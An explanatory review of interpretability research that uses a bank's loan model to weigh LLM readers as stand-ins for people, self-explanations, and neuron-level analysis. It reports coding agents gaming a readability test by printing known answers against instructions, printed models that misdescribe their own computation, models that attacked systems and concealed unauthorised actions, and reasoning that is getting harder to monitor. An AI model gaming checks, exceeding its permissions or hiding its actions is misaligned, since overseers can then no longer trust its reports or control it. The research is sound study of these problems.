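share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. A list of three rules with a 20% error rate scores 0.23, which is better than the 0.24 scored by a list of five rules with a 19% error rate. The bank would have to decide whether one more correct decision in every hundred is worth two more rules for its officers to learn.

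Rudin's weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Billa and colleagues found that no interpretable method was consistently best at classification, and that a data set's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best. The bank would therefore have to try several interpretable methods before it could say none was good enough.

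## Letting a language model stand in for the human reader

A bank that wants to compare several interpretable models, each displayed in a few ways, would need hundreds of participants. Some researchers therefore give simulation tests to a large language model (LLM) instead of to people. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 24,560 combinations of settings with one LLM for about $7, which is what Slack and colleagues paid two participants.

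An LLM reader can be a substitute for people, in which case its score is useful only if people would get similar results. It can also be the intended audience, because software agents now train and read models when they analyse data. If the bank's analysts use such an agent, they need to know how well it reads a loan model, regardless of how well people would read it. But a good score for the agent isn't evidence about loan officers until someone has tested them too.

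### A test for models that software agents read

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, searched for models that are accurate and that an LLM can read. They test whether an LLM can read a model as follows:

1. A program generates data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus random noise, with a third input x₂ that has no effect.
2. It trains a model on the data and prints the model as text.
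3. An LLM, usually GPT-4o, receives only this text and a question about the model.
4. The program compares the LLM's answer with the correct one, allowing for a small numerical error, and records a pass or a fail.

The score is the share of 200 tests that the LLM passes. Across six kinds of test, the LLM must work out which inputs matter, what the model predicts for a given input, how a change in the input affects the output, which input would produce a given output, how the model is structured, and what the model predicts when the data follow a complicated function. The data are invented, so the LLM can't answer by recalling facts about loans or houses.

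One of their examples is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression whose training penalises large weights. The printed model is:

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

In one question, the LLM had to give the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97, and the LLM passed. In another, it had to find the value of x₀ that gives a prediction of 8.50 when the other inputs are 0. This requires working backwards: (8.50 − 0.01) / 2.98 ≈ 2.85. The LLM failed, although the equation contains all the information needed. Singh and colleagues suggest that a decision tree would make this kind of question easier, because its end points show the possible outputs.

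A loan officer with a calculator would need only one subtraction and one division. The failure may therefore have more to do with this LLM's arithmetic than with the equation's readability. The published example also gives 2.18 as the value of x₀ that leads to 8.50, but in the printed equation 2.18 leads to 6.51. If the answer key has the same error, the program would have marked a correct answer wrong.

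Other results also suggest that different things are difficult for LLMs and for people. In three tests, the LLM had to predict the output of models trained on linear data with two to four inputs, and it passed 29% of the time. In another three, the data had seven to nine inputs, all non-zero, and it passed 90% of the time. Judged by the number of operations, the second group should have been harder. With so few tests, the wording of the questions could explain the difference, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model is easy for people because an LLM passed.

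### Models that an agent designed for other agents

Singh and colleagues had coding agents search for models that do well on the test. An agent edited the code that defines a type of model, measured the model's accuracy on 65 data sets and its pass rate on 43 of the tests, recorded the results and tried another idea. Nine runs with Claude Code and Codex produced 467 models. The pass rates below come from the other 157 tests, which the agents did not use during the search.

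| Model | Share of tests passed | Average accuracy rank (0 is best, 1 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.69 | 0.60 or worse |
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| HingeEBM, one of the evolved models | 0.71 | 0.19 |

HingeEBM is nearly as accurate as the black box TabPFN, and the LLM answers about four times as many questions about HingeEBM as about TabPFN. HingeEBM leads linear regression in readability by only about three tests out of 157, so the two are best regarded as equally readable for GPT-4o.

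The evolved models also helped agents with whole analyses. Singh and colleagues used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 data sets that each come with a research question and an analysis by experts. GPT-4o compared the agents' analyses with the experts' and rated them from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. When agents had access to ten of the evolved models, their average ratings rose by between 8% and 73%, and the strongest agent gained the least. When prompts instead recommended existing packages of interpretable models, the ratings of the two weakest agents changed by at most 3.4%, so the gains don't seem to come just from recommending a package.

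One of the data sets concerns mortgage applications. HingeEBM prints a weight for every input, which made visible a small effect of the applicant's gender, the sort of effect the bank's auditor would look for. One agent's average rating on this data set rose from 4.6 to 8.6.

Singh and colleagues did not test people on any of these models, and they say it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for humans. A supplier could truthfully claim that GPT-4o answers 71% of the questions about HingeEBM from its printed text, but could not claim on this evidence that loan officers understand the model.

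Additive models show how much human and LLM readers can differ. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4, the score of EBM, an established additive model, fell to almost zero. A person would normally see EBM's curves as charts, but the LLM had to read a long printout.

### When the printed model is not the one that runs

Singh and colleagues examined ten of the best evolved models and found that in eight of them, the agent had designed the printed text separately from the calculation. HingeEBM, for example, can use a bent line for an input when it makes predictions, but it prints a single slope.

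Suppose the bank's model added 0.5 to the score for every 10,000 of income up to 40,000, and 0.1 for every 10,000 above that. A printout with a single weight of 0.3 would be easier to simulate, but using it would produce the wrong score for most applicants. In Lipton's terms, this printout is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a transparent model.

The tests catch some of these discrepancies because the program checks many answers against the trained model. But it checks others against the formula that generated the data, and a printout that misrepresents the model can pass those checks if it describes the data well. Anyone who receives a model as text should calculate a few outputs from it by hand and compare them with the software's outputs.

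Some agents also cheated. Several evolved models, most of them from Codex at its highest effort setting, did well on the 43 tests the agents were working with but much worse on the other 157. Singh and colleagues inspected these models and found that many printed the answers to the known tests as part of their text, which the agents had been told not to do. For the remaining models, scores on the two sets of tests had a correlation of 0.65. A buyer should therefore ask for a score on questions that neither the developer nor the developer's agent had seen.

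The score also depends on the LLM. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 ranked the models similarly (their scores had a correlation of 0.83), but GPT-5.4 was stricter. A large ensemble of gradient-boosted trees scored 0.53 with GPT-4o and 0.15 with GPT-5.4. When the text didn't contain the necessary information, GPT-5.4 often declined to answer, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a slightly different prompt, was more lenient than GPT-4o, so a pass rate means little unless the LLM and prompt are reported with it.

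### Scoring explanations with ConSim

ConSim uses the LLM as a substitute for people. It scores explanations of text classifiers, such as a neural network that reads a short biography and predicts the person's profession. The explanations consist of concepts, which are patterns in the network's internal values. Poché and colleagues mostly describe each concept by the words that activate it most. The test has three phases:

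1. **Initial phase.** The LLM receives a description of the task, and may also see which concepts matter for each profession.
2. **Learning phase.** It may see 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs, with or without the concepts behind each output.
3. **Evaluation phase.** It predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new biographies, without any explanations.

The score is the share of outputs that the LLM predicts correctly. As in Hase and Bansal's test, half of the cases are ones the classifier gets wrong, and runs without explanations provide a baseline.

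GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models ranked the methods of finding concepts in a similar order. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes a text only by adding concepts together, ranked best. Two older methods, PCA and SVD, did worse overall than no explanation. The agreement between LLMs is encouraging, but they could all differ from people in the same way. Poché and colleagues concede that they have no proof that people would rank the methods similarly.

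They also noticed a problem in their results. When GPT-4o-mini was given the real names of the professions, explanations made no detectable difference to its score. It seemed to work out each person's profession without using the concepts.

### When the LLM solves the task itself

In September 2026, Poché and different colleagues repeated the test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using six data sets and four LLMs of up to 15 billion parameters. They also added two other kinds of explanation, word highlighting and written reasons.

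In one version, the LLM received only the task description and the class names. It had no information about the classifier, such as explanations or examples of its outputs, but it still scored above 0.7 on several data sets.

A score of 0.7 is suspicious because always naming the true profession would earn only 0.5 on a balanced test, where the classifier is right in half the cases. With 100 biographies, that score requires 70 matches. At most 50 can come from cases the classifier got right, so the LLM must have reproduced at least 20 of the classifier's 50 errors, or 40%. If it matched only 45 of the correct outputs, it must have reproduced 25 errors, or half.

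The LLM and the classifier must therefore tend to give the same wrong answers. Both might answer "surgeon" for the biography of a dentist who performs operations, for example, and some of the labels treated as true may be wrong.

As in tests with people, comparing scores with and without explanations largely cancels out these shared mistakes, but the remaining differences were small. Explanations raised the scores of three of the four LLMs and lowered those of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The small differences could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the LLMs made little use of it.

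One example points to the second possibility. For a classifier meant to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. A person would presumably learn more from the first, but the LLM's average score was 0.712 with either.

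When the researchers told the LLM to reproduce the classifier's output even if it would have labelled the text differently, its scores generally fell. Explanations helped most clearly when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral comments, where the LLM couldn't do as well by classifying the text on its own.

These results fit the idea that the LLM mostly solves the task on its own, but they don't prove that it ignores explanations. The researchers didn't test larger LLMs or let the LLMs reason before answering. A stronger LLM might follow the instructions better, but it would also be better at solving the task without help.

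### Why hiding the class names doesn't repair the test

ConSim's original remedy was to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" became "Class 0". An LLM that recognises a surgeon's biography then can't answer until it works out which label means surgeon. With the names hidden, explanations clearly raised the scores.

But an explanation can do this just by revealing what the labels mean. If it shows that Class 0 means surgeon, the LLM can go back to classifying the biographies itself.

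*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* demonstrates this with a deliberately useless explanation that only names the class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. It doesn't show which words the classifier relies on or when it makes mistakes, yet it scored higher than every real method of finding concepts. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't be enough, because a synonym or description would also reveal the class.

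The same could happen at the bank. Suppose a developer renames the decisions "A" and "B", and an explanation reveals that A means approval. An LLM that knows lenders dislike missed payments could then predict many of the decisions without learning either cut-off in the bank's tree.

The researchers recommend several precautions, which can serve as a checklist for anyone who runs or reviews such a test:

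- **Use more of the model's errors.** If the model is wrong on 80 of 100 test cases, an LLM that always gives the true answer scores only 20%.
- **Include an explanation that only reveals the labels.** If it beats the real explanations, the ranking may be rewarding them for the same thing.
- **Use several LLMs.** Report the results for each one separately, and prefer the more capable ones.
- **Repeat the test on enough random samples of cases.** Report how large the differences are as well as whether they are statistically significant.
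- **Choose new or difficult tasks.** The LLM shouldn't be able to solve them from what it already knows.

### How well LLM readers agree with people

ConSim's case for replacing people relied on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024). That paper repeated one earlier human study with seven LLMs. Participants in the original study judged how helpful explanations were, predicted an app's output and rated their own confidence. The app decided whether a person was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe.

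The two best LLMs reproduced six of the nine statistical results. The LLMs did best on the prediction task, which is the closest to a simulation test, and worst on confidence. Larger models did not reliably match people better, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 matched them better than the 70-billion-parameter version. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues note that they used only one study and that the LLMs may have seen its materials in training.

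Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 newer models on adaptations of five human studies. They compared how people and LLMs ranked the explanations, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

| Study | What the explanations were for | Average correlation |
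|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Persuading people to watch a film | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Learning to predict an outcome | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Using an AI system's advice well | 0.67 |
| Model improvement | Correcting training data | 0.57 |
| Recourse | Advising rejected loan applicants | 0.51 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the teaching, reliance and model improvement studies each compared only three conditions. Of the six possible rankings of three conditions, one has a correlation of 1 with the human ranking and two have 0.5, so an LLM that ranked the conditions at random would reach 0.5 or more half the time. The teaching study provides stronger evidence because 13 of the 14 models had a positive correlation, although models with similar training may share their mistakes.

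The recourse figure measures how consistently an LLM was less willing to follow advice that required bigger changes. It doesn't directly measure agreement with people. People showed this tendency only moderately, so an LLM with a higher figure is not necessarily more like them.

LLMs and people also took somewhat different tests. The original teaching study was about blood alcohol, but LLMs probably know the formula for it, so Kenny and colleagues gave them invented data instead. In the human studies they used as a reference, the three groups scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%. With differences that small, another group of people might have produced a different ranking.

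Kenny and colleagues also explain how an LLM can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are far from people's. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and e₁ and e₂ the amounts by which the LLM's scores differ from them. The LLM is certain to preserve the order if:

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

Suppose loan officers predict 70% of decisions correctly with a rule list and 60% with a table of weights, while an LLM scores 95% and 90%. The LLM's scores are 25 and 30 points too high, but the rule list still ranks first because these errors differ by only 5 points, less than the officers' gap of 10. If the officers had scored 70% and 67%, the same errors would give the LLM 95% and 97%, and the table of weights would rank first on the LLM's scores.

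LLM readers are therefore least reliable when the explanations differ by only a few points, as they often do in tests with people. Running the LLM more times doesn't solve this. Kenny and colleagues found that samples of 100 runs reproduced about 93% of the pairwise comparisons in an LLM's full results. The LLM's ranking can be this stable and still not match the results of tests with people.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gives the closest comparison of individual answers. In it, 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. On the same questions, an LLM reader's predictions matched theirs 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, while random guessing would have matched 50% of the time.

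The explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. On a wider set of questions, they raised the accuracy of two LLM readers, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and about 31 for the weaker. Part of the LLMs' gain may come from answering more often, because they could decline to guess and doing so seems to have counted against them. Even so, a developer who tested only LLMs would have greatly overestimated how much these explanations help people.

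Kenny and colleagues recommend LLM readers as a complement to user studies, for example to choose which explanations to test with people. The bank could use several LLMs to narrow twelve ways of displaying its model to two or three, and then test those with loan officers. Including one display that the LLMs ranked low would also be sensible, since the officers might do better with it than the LLMs did.

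## Judging models too large for anyone to work through

An LLM can also be the model that people want to understand. Suppose the bank uses one to read each loan application and recommend a decision. Nobody could work through its calculation by hand, but the supplier might still claim that the LLM's explanations make it predictable, that its parts have clear meanings, or that it can teach people how it behaves.

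### Five centuries for one token

An LLM writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, it uses almost every parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, has about 8 billion parameters, so one token takes roughly:

2 × 8 billion = 16 billion operations

A person who did one operation per second without sleeping would need about 507 years to produce one token. A recommendation of 100 tokens would take about 50,000 years, not counting the tokens of the application or the steps in which the model compares tokens with each other.

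Even if a week per token counted as reasonable time, one person would take about 26,000 times too long. A thousand people who shared the work perfectly could finish a token in six months, but the model still wouldn't be simulatable, because none of them could contemplate the entire model at once. Some LLMs use only part of their network for each token, but even with 3 billion parameters in use, a token would take one person 190 years.

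### Predicting a model from its own explanations

People can ask an LLM to explain its answers. The explanation is more text from the same model, so it doesn't show the calculation that produced the answer and may not describe it correctly. It can still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do on related inputs.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues introduced a test based on counterfactual simulation. An LLM answers a question and explains its answer, and someone else then predicts the LLM's answer to a follow-up question. They measured the accuracy of these predictions only when the predictor had seen the explanation, so their scores don't measure how much the explanation helped.

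Some follow-up questions also asked about things the explanation didn't cover. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, one has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

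In January 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* added the missing baseline and compared seven ways of writing follow-up questions. In three of them, LLMs wrote the questions. The other four each changed the original question in a specific way, for example from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" The table shows how often the 28 human participants correctly predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers.

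| Follow-up questions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Contradict an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Add background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replace a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Change a word such as "all" or "some" | 82% | 84% |

Each row has 100 questions, so even the largest gain is only six more correct predictions. The type of question made much more difference than the explanation. Many participants assumed that the model would repeat its first answer, which works when the follow-up is nearly the same question. This may also be why they did worse than guessing when the follow-up contradicted an assumption.

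Explanations raised participants' confidence much more than their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while overall accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Participants' written comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. But a persuasive detail could mislead them. In the study's example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, a participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers' work to be dangerous.

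### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

The same two researchers, Hong and Roth (2026), then compared self-explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, they gave three small LLMs 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini predicted an LLM's answer to the second question, first without and then with an explanation of that LLM's answer to the first.

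A program obtained the attributions by altering parts of the passage and recording how the answer changed. A template then turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the most influential sentence. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, from the lowest to the highest of the three LLMs.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
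|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and its key words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose by an LLM | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or part of a word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

This conflicts with the January results, in which reasons written after the answer helped LLM readers slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. The weaker reader gained an average of 31.5 points from reasons written after the answer and 30.2 from step-by-step reasoning, while the stronger reader gained 15.6 and 14.9.

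The tasks probably account for much of the difference. The January questions were about general knowledge, and a short justification could supply the decisive fact. In June, the reader had to find an answer in a passage or notice that it didn't contain one. In one published example, the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. A reader who gets this fact from the model's reasoning can tell that a question about when the Eastern office was founded has no answer, without learning anything particular to the model. The studies also examined different LLMs, and neither isolated the cause.

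Hong and Roth checked how much of the gain was specific to each model by giving GPT-5 mini one LLM's reasoning and asking it to predict another. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Those two models' own reasoning raised it by an average of 20.3 points, so Llama's reasoning provided about 90% of that benefit. Most of the gain seems to come from the reasoning helping GPT-5 mini with the task, the same shortcut that undermines other tests with LLM readers.

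### A more favourable result

Mayne and colleagues designed their test to make such shortcuts less useful. They took 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Each of 18 LLMs answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other LLMs then predicted that model's answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

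They report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible. If a₀ is the accuracy without explanations and a₁ the accuracy with them, then:

normalized gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced normalized gains of 11% to 37%, corresponding to accuracy increases of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

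Explanations from the model itself also helped more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. General help with the task can't easily explain this difference. Hong and Roth found a similar but small advantage.

By the same formula, the people in the January study gained only about 5%. They were predicting an older model's answers to different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Mayne and colleagues tested no people, so their result doesn't show that a loan officer would benefit as much as an LLM did.

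For about 6% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five LLM readers to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

When LLMs predicted people's incomes, the models' explanations were more often misleading if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers therefore do not think the models were mostly hiding social bias. The models may instead explain poorly how they use the most relevant facts.

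Chance could also account for some of the failures. An LLM can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this. Mayne and colleagues collected only one output per case. If the bank's LLM recommended approval on 60% of runs for one applicant, a wrong prediction about a single run would be weak evidence against its explanation. The bank should therefore run each test case several times.

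*From Plausible to Actionable* also notes that asking an LLM for explanations can make its answers less accurate. If a bank tests an LLM with explanations switched on and then uses it without them, the LLM may behave somewhat differently in use than it did in testing.

### What the neurons would have to mean

A supplier could instead claim that the LLM is decomposable, which means that people can understand each of its inputs, parameters and calculations. Research on this has focused on neurons. A neuron in a language model calculates a number, called its activation, from the values it receives. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to a running total that the network passes from layer to layer.

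Knowing what every neuron does would be a large step towards decomposability, but the weights that connect the neurons would also need a meaning, as would the steps that move information from one token to another.

Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons directly because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own represents several unrelated concepts with the same neuron. They therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead.

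In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this evidence had been misread. Cat faces and car fronts both have a V-shaped outline, and the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames. On this view, a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and later comes to respond to related ones. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. If the two sides were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons, and even in those neurons, the two jobs could differ.

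Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Whether these count as one meaning or several depends on how much variation the definition allows. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, adds that the rise from 1.7% of neurons in 2023 to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, an older model. Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL is about 70%.

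Other studies support the narrower claim that neurons are a reasonable unit to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

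*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, which connects two prompts that otherwise look unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron is active had not mentioned the name.

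Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They counted cases rather than neurons, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. Their figure also can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, which describes poles across all their uses.

### From neurons to the whole network

In the bank's small neural network, the income unit and the missed-payment unit were each easy to understand, but nobody could tell from the units alone that an income above 80,000 outweighs two missed payments, because that depends on how the network combines the two units' results.

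An LLM has vastly more combinations. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and larger groups can matter too. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda imagines that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but giving each neuron a harmless label wouldn't rule out such a combination.

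Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could interpret them, but no single neuron contained the fact. The bank could not tell whether its LLM used an applicant's nationality just by switching off one "nationality" neuron.

Larger models may require people to follow more neurons at a time, even if each neuron is easy to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a pseudonymous researcher measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the predictions of 23 open models almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The post is short and has been little discussed, so the result needs confirmation.

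An auditor would need about 850 hours just to read the labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons, at ten seconds each. AI agents can do much of this work, but plausible labels can be wrong. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent test each label on 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revise the label. They mostly studied features from sparse autoencoders.

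One feature's first label concerned knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. Further tests showed that the feature responded to informal French in such texts. Revised descriptions were better than the first ones for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the LLM that wrote them. For some features, no single description was adequate, so the agent reported several.

Understanding only some of a model's neurons is still useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than a keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that someone had trained into a model. An auditor at the bank could look for a suspected fault in the same way, though finding nothing would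 not prove that the LLM had no faults.

### Why Anthropic changed its aim

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on trying to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

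Anthropic made this change partly because its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out what led a model to act as it did, and they can't wait for a complete theory of the network.

Another reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This also limits what the tests of self-explanations can establish, because explanations that helped predict a 2025 model's behavior may not help as much with its successor.

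As written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Shone and Dunlap mention one kind of tool for this, a separate model that describes the activity in ordinary language. If the bank's LLM wrote only about an applicant's income, but the description mentioned the applicant's nationality, that would be a good reason to investigate. A description that mentioned only income would be weaker evidence that nationality played no part, because the tool might have missed it.

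Such a translation is a post-hoc explanation, even though it starts from the model's internal activity, so someone still has to check that it is right. The bank could check it by changing the nationality in otherwise identical applications and comparing the recommendations.

### Learning about a model by talking to it

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that LLMs help people understand them by adapting to what each person knows, as a good teacher does. A written explanation is the same for every reader. In "agentic interpretability", an LLM talks with a person, builds up a picture of what that person knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the person understand the LLM better.

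For example, a loan officer might ask the bank's LLM why it recommended a refusal. From the officer's questions, the LLM could infer that the officer understands missed payments but thinks each one has the same effect on the probability of repayment. It could then describe two invented applicants, have the officer predict its recommendation for each, explain any the officer got wrong, and use those mistakes to choose what to cover next.

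Kim and colleagues are especially interested in teaching people what machines have learned but people don't know. They build on research in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from the program AlphaZero. An LLM version of this teaching could identify which positions a player understands and set puzzles slightly beyond that level. Their paper proposes a research programme with hypothetical examples and reports no experiment in which people learned more this way.

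They acknowledge that the approach may miss things. A conversation covers only what happens to come up, so it is an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation. Models also often can't explain why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to explain the grammar. An LLM that works badly with long documents may not warn the loan officer about it.

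A conversation also leaves nothing that other people can inspect the way they can a printed tree. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which the officer could check and correct. An auditor would then have a document to examine, but it would still be the model's own account.

Evaluation is difficult because the person's replies are part of the method. Two loan officers who start with the same question may have different conversations, and the LLM's replies can vary too. This makes results hard to reproduce and the effect of any one change hard to isolate. Kim and colleagues think LLMs could stand in for people during development, but they see teaching real people as the final goal.

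They suggest testing whether people can predict the model's outputs on new cases after the conversation, or whether they do better at a task such as chess. The bank could randomly assign its officers to talk with the LLM or to read a written explanation for the same length of time, then have them all predict the same set of recommendations. Asking the officers how well they understood the LLM would not be enough, because explanations in the January study greatly raised people's confidence but had little effect on their accuracy. An explanation tailored to the listener could be even more persuasive.

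The proposal depends most on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most advanced LLMs did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw a chance to learn from models while that remained true. The cover-ups that Lindsey describes make cooperation less safe to assume. Kim and colleagues concede that if a model deceives people successfully, conversation may not be the right tool, and methods that inspect the model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better.

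They also suggest that researchers question a model while switching parts of it off or making them more active, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to give answers consistent with what the researchers saw inside it. This could expose some lies, but it would work only as well as the researchers' methods for reading the model's internals.
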